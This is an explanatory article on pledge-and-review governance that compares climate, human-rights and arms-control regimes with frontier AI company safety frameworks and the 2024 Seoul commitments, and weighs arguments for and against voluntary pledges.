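# Pledge and review for frontier AI safety commitments

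## What pledge and review means

Pledge and review is a way of governing in which each party writes its own commitment, reports on what it has done, lets others examine the record and then makes a new commitment. Governments tend to use it when there is no authority above them and they cannot agree on a common rule. Tol (2016), in *The Structure of the Climate Debate*, points out that countries raise peacekeeping forces and respond to epidemics in much this way. They meet, assess what is needed, each offer what they can spare, and later scale the effort up or down. Tol, an economist, calls the method messy and often inadequate, but prefers it to the two decades of climate negotiation that preceded it. Since 2023, AI companies and governments have used parts of the method for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

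Most experience with pledge and review comes from older regimes. The largest is the Paris Agreement on climate change, which almost all the world's states agreed to in December 2015. Each country writes a new climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), every five years.

Under the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), other states review every UN member state's human rights record about every four and a half years, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of the Reports*. The UN Human Rights Council (2007) adopted the rules for the review in June of that year.

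Arms control has a more limited version of pledge and review. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection body. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures (CBMs), about relevant laboratories and activities.

### The working parts

Pledge and review arrangements can differ widely, mainly in who writes the pledge, whether a common format applies, how often the pledge comes up for renewal, who reviews it, what the reviewer can see, and what follows a bad review.

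In the purest case, the party alone writes the pledge. Article 4 of the *Paris Agreement*, under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), obliges each country to prepare and communicate an NDC that it "intends to achieve", and to pursue domestic measures with that aim. It does not oblige the country to achieve the NDC. In the UPR, by contrast, other governments do most of the drafting by making recommendations. Russia, for example, once recommended that the United Kingdom set up a national programme against prison overcrowding. UPR Info's *States under review* explains that the state under review marks each recommendation "supported" or "noted". The pledge consists largely of the recommendations the state supports.

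Pledges can be compared only if they share a common format, and the first round under Paris had none. Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Paris*, count 160 submissions covering 187 countries by mid-December 2015, each in whatever form and detail the government chose. The American plan listed specific regulatory actions, while the Russian one was, in their judgement, neither ambitious nor specific. Negotiators later standardised the progress reports rather than the pledges. C2ES's *The Enhanced Transparency Framework* (2025), a discussion paper from an American climate policy institute, describes the reporting rules. Every two years, each country files an emissions inventory built on shared methods and a summary of its targets, the indicators it uses to track them and the latest figure for each indicator. Developing countries may relax some of these rules where their capacity is limited.

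The requirements for each new round matter more than the interval between rounds. Under Article 4, each NDC must go beyond the one before it, which makes the rule a ratchet. Tol observes that the rule doesn't specify how much or how fast ambition should rise. The parties also hold a global stocktake of their collective progress every five years, starting in 2023, and each country should draw on it when writing its next plan.

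In a draft paper, *Under What Conditions Does International Review Alter National Policy*, Hale (2016) surveys review bodies across several fields and finds that review in all of them has three elements: a report on the party's behaviour, a standard to compare it with, and a regular exchange in which the party has to explain itself. The standard can be a legal duty, the record of other parties or the party's own past behaviour. On this account, a company that only posts a report on its website has supplied the first element but not the comparison or the exchange.

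Reviewers may be peers or outsiders. Pagani's *Peer Review* defines peer review as the systematic examination of one state's performance by other states. The paper covers the practice at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. Peers understand the difficulties of the job and know that they will be reviewed in turn. The UN's Universal Periodic Review (UPR) is a peer review. FIACAT, an anti-torture federation, describes a three-hour session in which other states question the government and make recommendations, and three members of the Human Rights Council facilitate. The UN also uses outside reviewers. Under its covenant on civil and political rights, eighteen independent experts examine the reports that governments submit.

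The Paris Agreement uses both. A team of experts reads the country's report, and then other countries ask questions, first in writing and later in a meeting that observers may attend but where only governments may ask questions. According to C2ES, the experts may check whether the report follows the guidelines and how the country is progressing against its NDC, but they may not comment on whether the NDC is adequate. A country can therefore meet all the reporting guidelines even if its pledge is weak.

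The information available to reviewers limits what they can find. In the UPR, they start from a government report of about twenty pages, a ten-page compilation of material from UN bodies and a ten-page summary of submissions from NGOs and others, so the government cannot control everything they read. All three documents are public before the session, according to UNDG, the UN's development group. For a climate report, the country itself chooses whether experts visit, meet centrally to review several countries at once, or read the papers from their desks, although the guidelines call for regular visits. A government that reads another's CBM declaration has only the declaration and whatever its own intelligence services can add.

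The rules usually impose few consequences for a bad review. The Paris Agreement provides for a compliance committee that must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", and a country may leave on a year's notice once it has been a party for three years. In the UN's Universal Periodic Review (UPR), the reports for the next cycle should assess what the government did about the recommendations it received. Even a government that misses its review faces no automatic penalty. The United States missed its review for a second time on 10 November 2026, and Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) urged other governments to ensure there were consequences.

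Hale distinguishes reviews that test compliance, which tend to be adversarial and end in a definite finding, from "facilitative" reviews, which look for obstacles and suggest improvements. Most real reviews mix the two. The Paris Agreement uses the word "facilitative" several times.

### Common targets and inspection

Under a treaty with common targets, countries do the hard bargaining first. The simplest example is the ban in the Biological Weapons Convention, which applies equally to every member. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was less uniform. Rich countries accepted specific emission cuts measured against 1990, while developing countries accepted none. Keohane and Oppenheimer describe how the incentives changed between Kyoto and Paris. A government with a Kyoto target risked embarrassment if it missed the target, whereas before Paris a government risked embarrassment if it submitted no plan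 at all. That brought nearly everyone in but postponed the question of how to divide the burden. Hale concludes that, in pledge and review generally, the review has to make countries do more if the negotiation no longer does.

Inspection also differs in that an inspector gathers evidence that the inspected party has not selected. For example, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit declared plants and compare what they find with the declaration. Checking a declaration against evidence that the declaring party does not control is called verification. A pledge-and-review arrangement can include verification, and climate experts' visits to capitals are a small step towards it, though the experts plan these visits closely with the governments concerned.

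### What counts as tightening

Critics and defenders of pledge and review often argue past each other because they are measuring different things. Tightening, as used here, means movement over successive rounds on four measures:

- **Participation:** how many parties take part.
- **Content:** how demanding and precise their pledges are.
- **Delivery:** how far they do what they pledged.
- **Checking:** how well somebody tests their reports.

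If the rounds go on but pledges, delivery and checking do not improve, the arrangement is stagnating, however many parties have joined.

A hypothetical example shows how some measures can improve while others worsen. Six towns share a polluted lake. In the first round, four towns each pledge to cut their sewage by 10 tonnes a year. All four succeed, and a university laboratory confirms the total cut of 40 tonnes by sampling at the outflow pipes. In the second round, all six towns each pledge 20 tonnes. The laboratory has lost its funding, so the towns report their own cuts, which total 60 of the promised 120 tonnes.

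Participation has risen by half and the size of each pledge has doubled, but delivery has dropped from 100 per cent to 50. The lake may still be better off than in the earlier round, because 60 tonnes is more than 40. This is uncertain because checking has collapsed, and the only evidence for the 60 tonnes is what the towns themselves report.

Hale similarly distinguishes states' compliance with an agreement from cooperation that produces a common benefit. Governments can comply perfectly with an agreement that requires nothing of them. Many fall short of the World Health Organization's demanding International Health Regulations but still improve their health systems by trying to meet them. Interpreting a party's delivery rate therefore requires knowing what it promised.

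### Company safety frameworks

AI companies make two kinds of pledges. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its frontier models. A summit commitment is a non-binding promise that companies or governments make at or through a high-level government meeting.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It has a stake in these frameworks because it introduced the concept in 2023, but it quotes them at length, so readers can check its summary.

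A typical framework centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. The company starts from a feared outcome, most often a biological weapon, a major cyberattack or AI research that runs largely without people. It describes what a model would need to be able to do to make that outcome more likely, then tests its models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must add safeguards.

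The version of OpenAI's framework that METR compares had two thresholds for biology. A model was at "High" if it could meaningfully help novices who had basic training create a known biological threat, and at "Critical" if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI promised not to release a model at High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company itself decided what was sufficient. At Critical, it also required safeguards during development.

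Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has them can run the model without the company's restrictions. The other safeguards limit what users can get out of a released model. METR found the first kind in eleven of the twelve frameworks and the second kind in all twelve. Nine frameworks had capability thresholds; those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not.

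The promise to stop applies when safeguards fall short. Nine companies set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development. Amazon, Naver and xAI set them only for release, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere for neither. Meta, whose wording was among the plainest, said it would stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk.

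All twelve companies said they would update their frameworks, and they do. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the version that METR quotes. Publication is also no longer purely voluntary, since California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, though each developer still drafts its own.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the UK government announced that it and South Korea had secured sixteen companies' agreement to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the main summit commitment for companies. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates,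 and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Wilhelm (2025), in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, puts the total at twenty, with NVIDIA among the newcomers.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which links the two kinds of AI pledge. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The text sets out what the companies should do in eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three outcomes.

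The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. They are to assess risk across a model's life, including before release, and set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They are to explain how they chose these thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments where appropriate. They must say how they will keep risk below the thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", they commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep the risk below the thresholds. They also promise to keep investing in their ability to do this.

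The second outcome, accountability, takes up a single paragraph. Companies are to adhere to the commitments on risk and assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to do so.

The third is transparency. Companies are to publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should share more detail with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". They are also to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models, frameworks and adherence to those frameworks. A company could satisfy the literal wording of this last clause by explaining that no outsiders take part.

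The Seoul text has two elements of pledge and review, a pledge and a loose duty to report, but it names no reviewer and sets no date for a second round. A company may change its approach as the science develops if it announces the change publicly and gives its reasons. The text has no ratchet to stop the new approach from being weaker.

The table sets out the working parts of the two AI arrangements beside those of the older regimes.

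| | Paris Agreement | UPR | CBMs | Company safety framework | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the pledge** | Each country | Other states recommend; the reviewed state chooses what to support | No new pledge; each state declares its own laboratories and activities | The company | One shared text, under which each company writes its own framework |
| **Common format** | None for the first plans; shared tables for progress reports | Length limits for the documents | Standard forms | None | None, but a list of required contents |
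| **Renewal** | New plan every five years, report every two | About every four and a half years | Every year | When the company decides, within any legal limits | One deadline, February 2025; no second round |
| **Who reviews** | Experts, then other countries | Other states | No formal reviewer; other states may read them | Mainly the company; outsiders if it invites them | Nobody named |
| **What the reviewer can see** | Emissions inventory and progress data, sometimes with a visit | Government report, UN material, NGO submissions | The declaration | Internal test results for insiders; published material for everyone else | What the company publishes, with more for home governments "as appropriate" |
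| **What follows a bad review** | Suggestions for improvement; a non-punitive committee | Follow-up in the next cycle | Nothing by rule | The company decides, within any legal limits | Nothing specified |

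## The case for starting with weak pledges and tightening them

Supporters of pledge and review mostly accept that the first pledges will be weak. They argue that an agreement is more likely to grow stronger if it starts out weak with nearly everyone in it than if it starts out demanding and few sign. Early trade talks, for example, concentrated on the highest tariffs, which governments had their own reasons to cut. As Keohane and Oppenheimer recount, governments later built on those deals to create the World Trade Organization, which also settles disputes.

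Falkner, a scholar of climate politics, sees a similar chance in the Paris Agreement but is less sure that governments will deliver, because they have tended to announce lofty climate goals and then avoid the hard decisions.

### Cheap entry

A government that writes its own pledge can fit it to its domestic politics. Keohane and Oppenheimer therefore expected national climate plans to meet less opposition at home than the targets in the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified and Canada abandoned. But a government can also write a pledge that requires it to do almost nothing. In *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, Harstad (2020) used an economic model to work out when having more members makes up for weaker pledges.

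In the model, countries decide how far to cut emissions beyond what they would do anyway. Leaving aside the value of later agreements, a country's gain from joining is

*U* = α*X* − ½β*x*²

Here *X* is the other members' total pledge, *x* is the country's own pledge, and α and β scale the benefits and costs. Doubling a pledge quadruples its cost.

At Kyoto, negotiators traded concessions, so a country's target partly reflected what it was worth to the others. Harstad treats this as bargaining in which each pledge gives everyone's gains equal weight. Under pledge and review, a country proposes only its own contribution and gives the other members' gains a weight *w* that is less than 1. With *n* members, each one pledges

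*x* = *w*(*n* − 1)α/β

Harstad (2022), in *A Theory of Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, explains why countries in the model give some weight to each other's interests when they pledge, whereas a purely selfish country would pledge nothing extra. Every party must approve the full set of pledges, and nobody knows how much delay the others will tolerate. A country that offers too little risks a rejection and another round of talks, so it offers more than it would like. Laboratory experiments have also found that the weight on others' interests is above zero, according to Harstad's slides on *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*.

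If membership is fixed, a lower weight shrinks the pledges and leaves every member worse off. But countries can stay out and still enjoy the cuts that others make. In the model, members prefer to stay in only while

*n* ≤ 1 + 2/*w*

Suppose α and β both equal 1. With equal weight (*w* = 1), at most three countries join, and each pledges 2 units, for a total of 6. If *w* is 0.1, the group can grow to 21. Each member still pledges 2 units, because its cuts now benefit twenty other countries instead of two, and the total is 42. The larger group holds together because cost falls faster than benefit as pledges shrink. If all members halve their pledges, each one's benefit halves but its cost falls to a quarter.

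A shallow agreement does better than a deep one only if many countries could join and few of them would have joined a deep one. Harstad illustrates this with Paris, where 195 members imply a weight of about 1/97. On those numbers, the countries that would join either kind of agreement prefer the Paris method only if they number 28 or fewer, and Kyoto set binding targets for more than that, 37. Frontier AI has far fewer potential members than climate policy, so wide participation is probably less of an advantage there.

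### Learning and falling costs

A common rule can lock in a bad measure if nobody yet knows what works. When parties write different pledges, each can try its own measures and copy those that succeed elsewhere. Sabel and Victor, who proposed a new approach to coordinating climate policy in *Making the Paris Process More Effective* (2016), have long argued for treating national efforts as experiments. For such experiments to work, the parties must compare results regularly, and those that contribute nothing must face some penalty. Palm oil producers, for example, made substantial progress against deforestation when they risked losing the European market.

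Experience can also lower the cost of meeting the next pledge. After governments agreed in 1987 to restrict chemicals that damage the ozone layer, industry quickly found cheap substitutes, which made tougher limits easier to accept. Falling costs were only part of the reason, however. Keohane and Oppenheimer point out that governments also threatened trade sanctions, and that the threat was credible because there were few likely violators.

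Harstad's model includes a similar feedback. A country with a larger pledge invests more in renewable energy, and later rounds start from that larger capacity. But frequent renewal weakens the incentive to invest. Any capacity a country adds will increase the cuts it makes in the next round, and those cuts mostly benefit other countries, so it invests less as that round approaches. In the last period before new pledges, countries in the model invest no more than they would without an agreement.

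### Why parties mostly keep their word

For pledges to tighten, parties have to take them seriously even though nobody can force them to. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that governments generally do. They offered this propensity to comply as a working assumption and gave reasons to find it plausible, but did not claim to have measured it. They doubted that anyone could, because it is unclear how to weigh, for example, Iraq's respect for Turkey's border against its invasion of Kuwait.

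One reason governments keep to treaties is that officials have little time. Once a treaty exists, following it is the routine, and an official who wants to break it has to persuade the rest of the bureaucracy. Governments also avoid treaties that ignore their interests, and years of negotiation can change what they take those interests to be. Finally, governments feel bound by what they sign and expect others to feel the same. Chayes and Chayes cite the cold-war treaty limiting missile defences. Without it, the United States would have answered a Soviet defence system with a limited military or political move. If the Soviet Union had built the same system in breach of the treaty, the reaction would have damaged the whole relationship.

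Chayes and Chayes argue that most treaty breaches are not calculated. The treaty may be unclear, the government may lack money or staff, or the required changes may take longer than expected. Sanctions, which they consider costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, fix none of these problems. Clearer rules, technical help and more time suit such cases better. For the same reasons, they tolerate weak agreements. Governments that doubt they could all comply with strict rules may settle for loose ones, which can be "the beginning of increasingly serious and concerted attention to the problem".

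An agreement can still fail when its members comply with it. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention the whaling convention, whose members fully respected quotas so high that the whale population crashed. Their argument also concerns binding treaties that governments have negotiated at length. A company's safety framework is usually neither binding nor negotiated at length, but the point about routine may still apply, because once a safety test is on the release checklist, skipping it requires a decision.

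### Pressure at home and reputation abroad

Human rights treaties are hard to enforce, but local campaigners can use them to shame their government for falling short of a standard it has accepted. Keohane and Oppenheimer call treaties used this way "hooks", and they thought the Paris Agreement's effect would depend largely on whether climate campaigners could do the same with it. There is some evidence that even a voluntary pledge gives campaigners something to use. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019) describes survey experiments in which Americans were much more supportive of emissions controls in scenarios where their government had joined the Paris Agreement.

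Criticism from abroad may add to the pressure. Tingley and Tomz tested this in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, using four survey experiments on American adults, three in the autumn of 2018 and one in January 2021. In the first, 2,884 people read about a future in which the United States joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 per cent. Each person then read one of three randomly assigned accounts of what the government had done: passed no new laws, passed laws that cut emissions by 5 per cent, or passed laws that cut them by the full 25 per cent. Half also read that many countries said the United States "should be ashamed of itself". The table gives the share of respondents who approved of the government's actions.

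| Government's action | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| No new laws | 17% | 16% |
| 5 per cent cut | 64% | 42% |
| 25 per cent cut | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, a government that delivered all of its pledge won just nine points more approval than one that delivered a fifth of it. When other countries criticised the government only if it fell short, the difference grew to about thirty points.

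The other experiments varied the government's reply and the identity of the critics. For the 5 per cent cut, criticism alone lowered the government's approval by 22 points. The loss shrank to 8 points when the government apologised and promised to do more, but only to 16 when it told other countries not to meddle. Criticism from allies lowered approval no more than criticism from others. Republicans also reacted less than Democrats in the first experiment, where their approval of the 5 per cent cut fell by 15 points, compared with 24 among Democrats.

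These are large effects, but the conditions were favourable. The respondents knew exactly what the government had promised and delivered, and everyone in the criticism group heard the criticism. The scenario was also hypothetical, and the respondents were American. *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* (2023), a report on research at UC San Diego, suggests that the mechanism can work in many other countries. Companies may be similar. Tingley and Tomz cite earlier experiments in which firms earned goodwill by taking partial steps on the environment, and other research in which criticism from campaign groups reduced that goodwill.

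Keohane and Oppenheimer questioned how far concern for reputation would sustain the Paris Agreement. Fear of embarrassment had led governments to join, but meeting and strengthening their pledges would be expensive. Unless governments could see what others were doing, some would quietly break their pledges and issue misleading statements. Keohane and Oppenheimer also described a possible "low-level" equilibrium, in which poor countries and some emerging economies pretend to fight climate change and rich countries pretend to pay them for it. Governments would protect their reputations while emissions continued much as before.

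### If-then commitments and the race to the top

Much of this reasoning reappears in the case for AI safety frameworks. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024) sets it out most fully. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. He is married to Anthropic's president, which gives him a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The capability thresholds in company frameworks are a type of if-then commitment, under which a developer must have certain protections in place or delay a model if it has a certain capability. Karnofsky's main example is a model whose advice could give a malicious non-expert a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could deploy such a model only in ways that reliably stopped a determined user from getting this advice, and would have to store the model's weights where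 terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them.

Joining is easy because the most demanding requirements apply only if dangerous capabilities appear. People who expect those capabilities soon can support the same commitment as people who doubt they will ever arrive, since the doubters expect to do little more than testing. The weakness is that the demanding requirements may take effect suddenly, when a company has a valuable model ready and rivals close behind.

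Karnofsky also expected companies to learn by trying. The ideal test for the weapons example would be to give novices a model and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can do this safely. Laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes come closer to this test but are slow and expensive, so most developers started with written questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but a model that does well may still fail at the real task, so developers need harder tests as models improve. If several companies try different tests and safeguards, the practical ones can become industry standards. In a later article, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) recommended that AI companies develop risk management much as they develop their products, by releasing early and iterating.

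Within a company, a framework is supposed to act as a "forcing function" that makes people do work they might otherwise postpone. If managers expect a model to reach a threshold in two years, they have to staff the security and safeguards teams now or accept a delayed release. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to prepare for its next level of protections. This is the company's own account, but outsiders could check such a claim against staffing and release dates.

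Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for a "race to the top" between companies, in which the first to adopt a good practice puts pressure on its rivals to match it. In Karnofsky's version, developers will compete to build strong protections if they can't release powerful models without them. This works most clearly if the condition applies to every developer. If it applies only to companies that volunteer, customers, staff or governments have to reward them for accepting it.

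Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. Early commitments could even include an escape clause letting a company stop complying if a developer outside the system was close to building a more capable model. In Karnofsky's example timeline from September 2024, one or two years of voluntary commitments would lead to formal standards and outside audits, and regulation could follow from about late 2026. On this view, the weak pledges are prototypes for law, whereas countries under the Paris Agreement are supposed to keep writing their own pledges indefinitely.

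### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms can fail separately, so the table lists a separate test for each. Some successes will be hard to attribute. A country may build solar farms because they have become cheap, with or without a climate pledge, and a company may hire security staff because it fears ordinary theft. The timing of a change and the reasons officials or managers give for it therefore matter as well as its direction.

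| Mechanism | What should happen if it works | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap entry** | Parties that joined with easy pledges stay and accept harder ones | Parties leave, or stop submitting pledges, when a round becomes costly |
| **Learning** | Parties copy measures and tests that worked elsewhere, and their pledges become more precise | New pledges ignore the results of the last round |
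| **Falling costs** | Pledges tighten soonest where the necessary technology has become cheaper | Costs fall but pledges stay the same |
| **Routine and help** | Most shortfalls come from unclear rules or lack of capacity, and shrink with assistance | Parties with ample capacity miss pledges they could afford to keep |
| **Domestic pressure** | Campaigners, legislators or employees cite the pledge, and conduct then changes | Hardly anyone at home mentions the pledge |
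| **Reputation** | Parties that delivered only part of a pledge do more after public criticism | Parties apologise or object, then carry on as before |
| **Forcing function** | A company builds safeguards before a model reaches the threshold, or delays the model | The company weakens the threshold or releases the model without the safeguards |
| **Race to the top** | Rivals adopt a stricter practice after one company introduces it | Rivals ignore the practice, or the first company drops it to keep up |

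## The case that voluntary pledges stall when rivals compete

Sceptics of pledge and review argue that when a safety measure costs one party money but protects everyone, each party does better by leaving the expense to the others, and that an unenforced promise does not change this. The argument does not depend on anyone being dishonest.

### Five developers and a unit of safety

Suppose five AI developers can each buy up to 10 units of safety, such as harder tests or better protection of model weights. A unit costs its buyer 1 and is worth 0.4 to each of the five, including the buyer, because all of them suffer if any model causes a disaster. If only one developer buys a unit, it gets back 0.4 and loses 0.6 overall. If all five buy one, each gets back 2 (five times 0.4), for a net gain of 1.

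The table gives one developer's net result when it buys all 10 units and when it buys none.

| What the other four do | It buys 10 units | It buys none |
|---|---|---|
| All four buy 10 | +10 | +16 |
| Two of them buy 10 | +2 | +8 |
| None of them buys any | −6 | 0 |

In every row, a developer is better off by 6 if it buys nothing. All five developers can work this out, so they all buy nothing and end up with 0, although each would have had 10 if all had bought. A developer that buys nothing while the others buy is free-riding, which means it benefits from their restraint without restraining itself.

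Now suppose all five developers publicly pledge to buy 10 units. If nobody enforces the pledge, each developer still gains 1 when everyone buys a unit but loses 0.6 on a unit it buys alone, so buying nothing remains the better choice. The pledge would make a difference if breaking it cost a developer more than 0.6 a unit, for instance in lost customers or legal penalties, or if it tied each developer's purchases to the others', as matching rules do.

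Economists call this kind of promise cheap talk. Barrett (2015), an economist who studies climate treaties, applied the term to the review process planned for the Paris climate agreement. In theory, that process should not affect behaviour. But earlier experiments had found that people respond to approval and disapproval even when these have no material effect on them, so the theory needed testing.

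### What review did in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, had 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play a game in 39 groups of five. Each player had five black chips worth 10 cents each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each, and could keep or contribute each chip. Every contributed chip paid 5 cents to each of the five players. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every player lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 cut the chance of that loss by two percentage points, so the chance reached zero at 100. A group had only 25 black chips, so it could not reduce the risk without contributing red ones.

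Above 50 chips, the incentives were close to those of the five developers. Contributing a red chip cost its owner €1 and gave each player a benefit worth 45 cents, 5 cents directly and 40 cents from the lower risk. Including a starting fund that players could not contribute, each player would finish with €24 if everyone contributed all their chips and could expect €14.50 if nobody contributed any.

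The instructions did not mention the climate. Players first proposed targets for the group, and the median proposal was adopted. Each player then pledged an amount and contributed in two stages. Players saw one another's figures after each step, and neither the target nor the pledges were binding. One version of the game had no review. In the other three, players graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 for very good to 6 for insufficient. They gave the grades after the pledges in one version, between the two contributions in another, and at the end in the third. The grades did not affect anyone's money.

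In all four versions, average pledges fell short of the targets and average contributions fell short of the pledges. Review mostly raised the targets. Players proposed 79 chips without review, and about 13 more when they knew they would grade one another after the pledges or at the end. Pledges also rose a little. Contributions hardly changed when the grading came after the pledges or between the two stages. When it came at the end, they were 19 per cent higher than without review, which lowered the average risk of the €20 loss from 84 to 62 per cent. With only ten groups in each of these two versions, that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.11).

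Eleven groups contributed at least 75 chips, while six contributed 50 or fewer, which made the loss certain. The failed groups had an average of 1.66 members who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, and the successful groups had almost none. Once the other players saw a free-rider, they cut their own second contribution. Pledges gave only limited warning of free-riding, because people who pledged little nearly always gave little, but people who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes very little.

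The game left out much of what defenders of pledges rely on. The players were strangers who met once, with no voters or campaigners watching and no later round in which to make a better pledge. In other ways the game favoured review, since it had only five players, who all measured their contributions in the same chips and could hide nothing. The game also lacked the veto in Harstad's model, where the other countries may reject the whole deal if one pledges too little. AI companies have no such veto either, because each publishes its own safety framework without needing its rivals' approval. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review did harm, and recommended keeping it and adding other measures, such as trade arrangements and agreements on particular gases.

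### High compliance with modest promises

Governments seem to comply with most of their treaties, which is better than this theory predicts. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is generally high but dispute what it proves. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. Governments choose their treaties in much the same way, so high compliance may show only that they promised little.

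On this view, the key feature of a treaty is its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it. As a treaty gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of keeping it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom illustrate this with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

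Their historical cases fit the pattern fairly well. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. The second allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which supporters of gradual tightening like to cite. *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations*, which advocates a different climate regime, makes a similar complaint about the Paris Agreement. It argues that China's first plan merely recorded a slowdown in coal use that smog had already caused.

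Where rules did become more demanding, enforcement usually grew with them. Under the old trade regime, governments used official sanctions only once. In the 1990s they agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers and also made authorisation to retaliate nearly automatic. Oil tankers are a clearer case. Limits on the oil that ships could discharge at sea had little success between 1954 and 1978. New rules then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks and allowed ports to detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

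Downs and colleagues call their opponents the "managerial school" because its members treat broken promises as problems to manage rather than offences to punish. Chayes and Chayes, its best-known members, had answered part of the criticism three years earlier. They argued that a treaty that starts shallow can deepen, since members can often change its technical rules by a vote, without negotiating a new treaty. They also argued that if violations become common, the likely cause is a bargain that never suited the parties, which punishment will not repair. In a passage that their critics quote, they added that openness can deter cheating even without sanctions, because a government that expects to be discovered also expects to gain less.

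Downs, Rocke and Barsoom concede that the missile and troop cuts at the end of the cold war were deep and had no provisions for enforcement, although the collapse of the Soviet system makes it hard to say how much the treaties themselves achieved. They also accept that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A weak pledge can therefore grow stronger if keeping it becomes easier. But by their argument, a good record of keeping easy promises is still poor evidence that a party will keep hard ones.

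### Why Anthropic will not promise to pause alone

Anthropic adopted a version of the sceptics' argument in February 2026, when it stopped promising to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. In the introduction to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to build safeguards while others carry on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit, and the world could end up less safe.

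Anthropic's argument goes further than the five-developer example, in which a developer that is the only one to buy safety loses money but leaves the other four better off. Anthropic argues that restraint by one company can leave everyone worse off. This requires that rivals don't slow down in response, and that the careful company does more for safety by staying at the front than it adds to the danger by building powerful models and speeding up the race. Anthropic offers no estimate for either condition.

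It also acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen", and the first years of its policy were more encouraging than the argument suggests. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) reported that in May 2025 it had introduced stronger safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons, on its own and at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies later added similar filters for biological weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. If so, the pledge led the company to do somewhat more than it otherwise would have. But Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy,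 and outsiders cannot easily check his claim.

The next level of safeguards was far more demanding. Many people took the old policy to mean that Anthropic would protect its model weights even from state-backed thieves once its models became capable enough, which its leaders thought could well happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the business almost as severely. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and withdrew the promise about future ones before it fell due, roughly as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have predicted.

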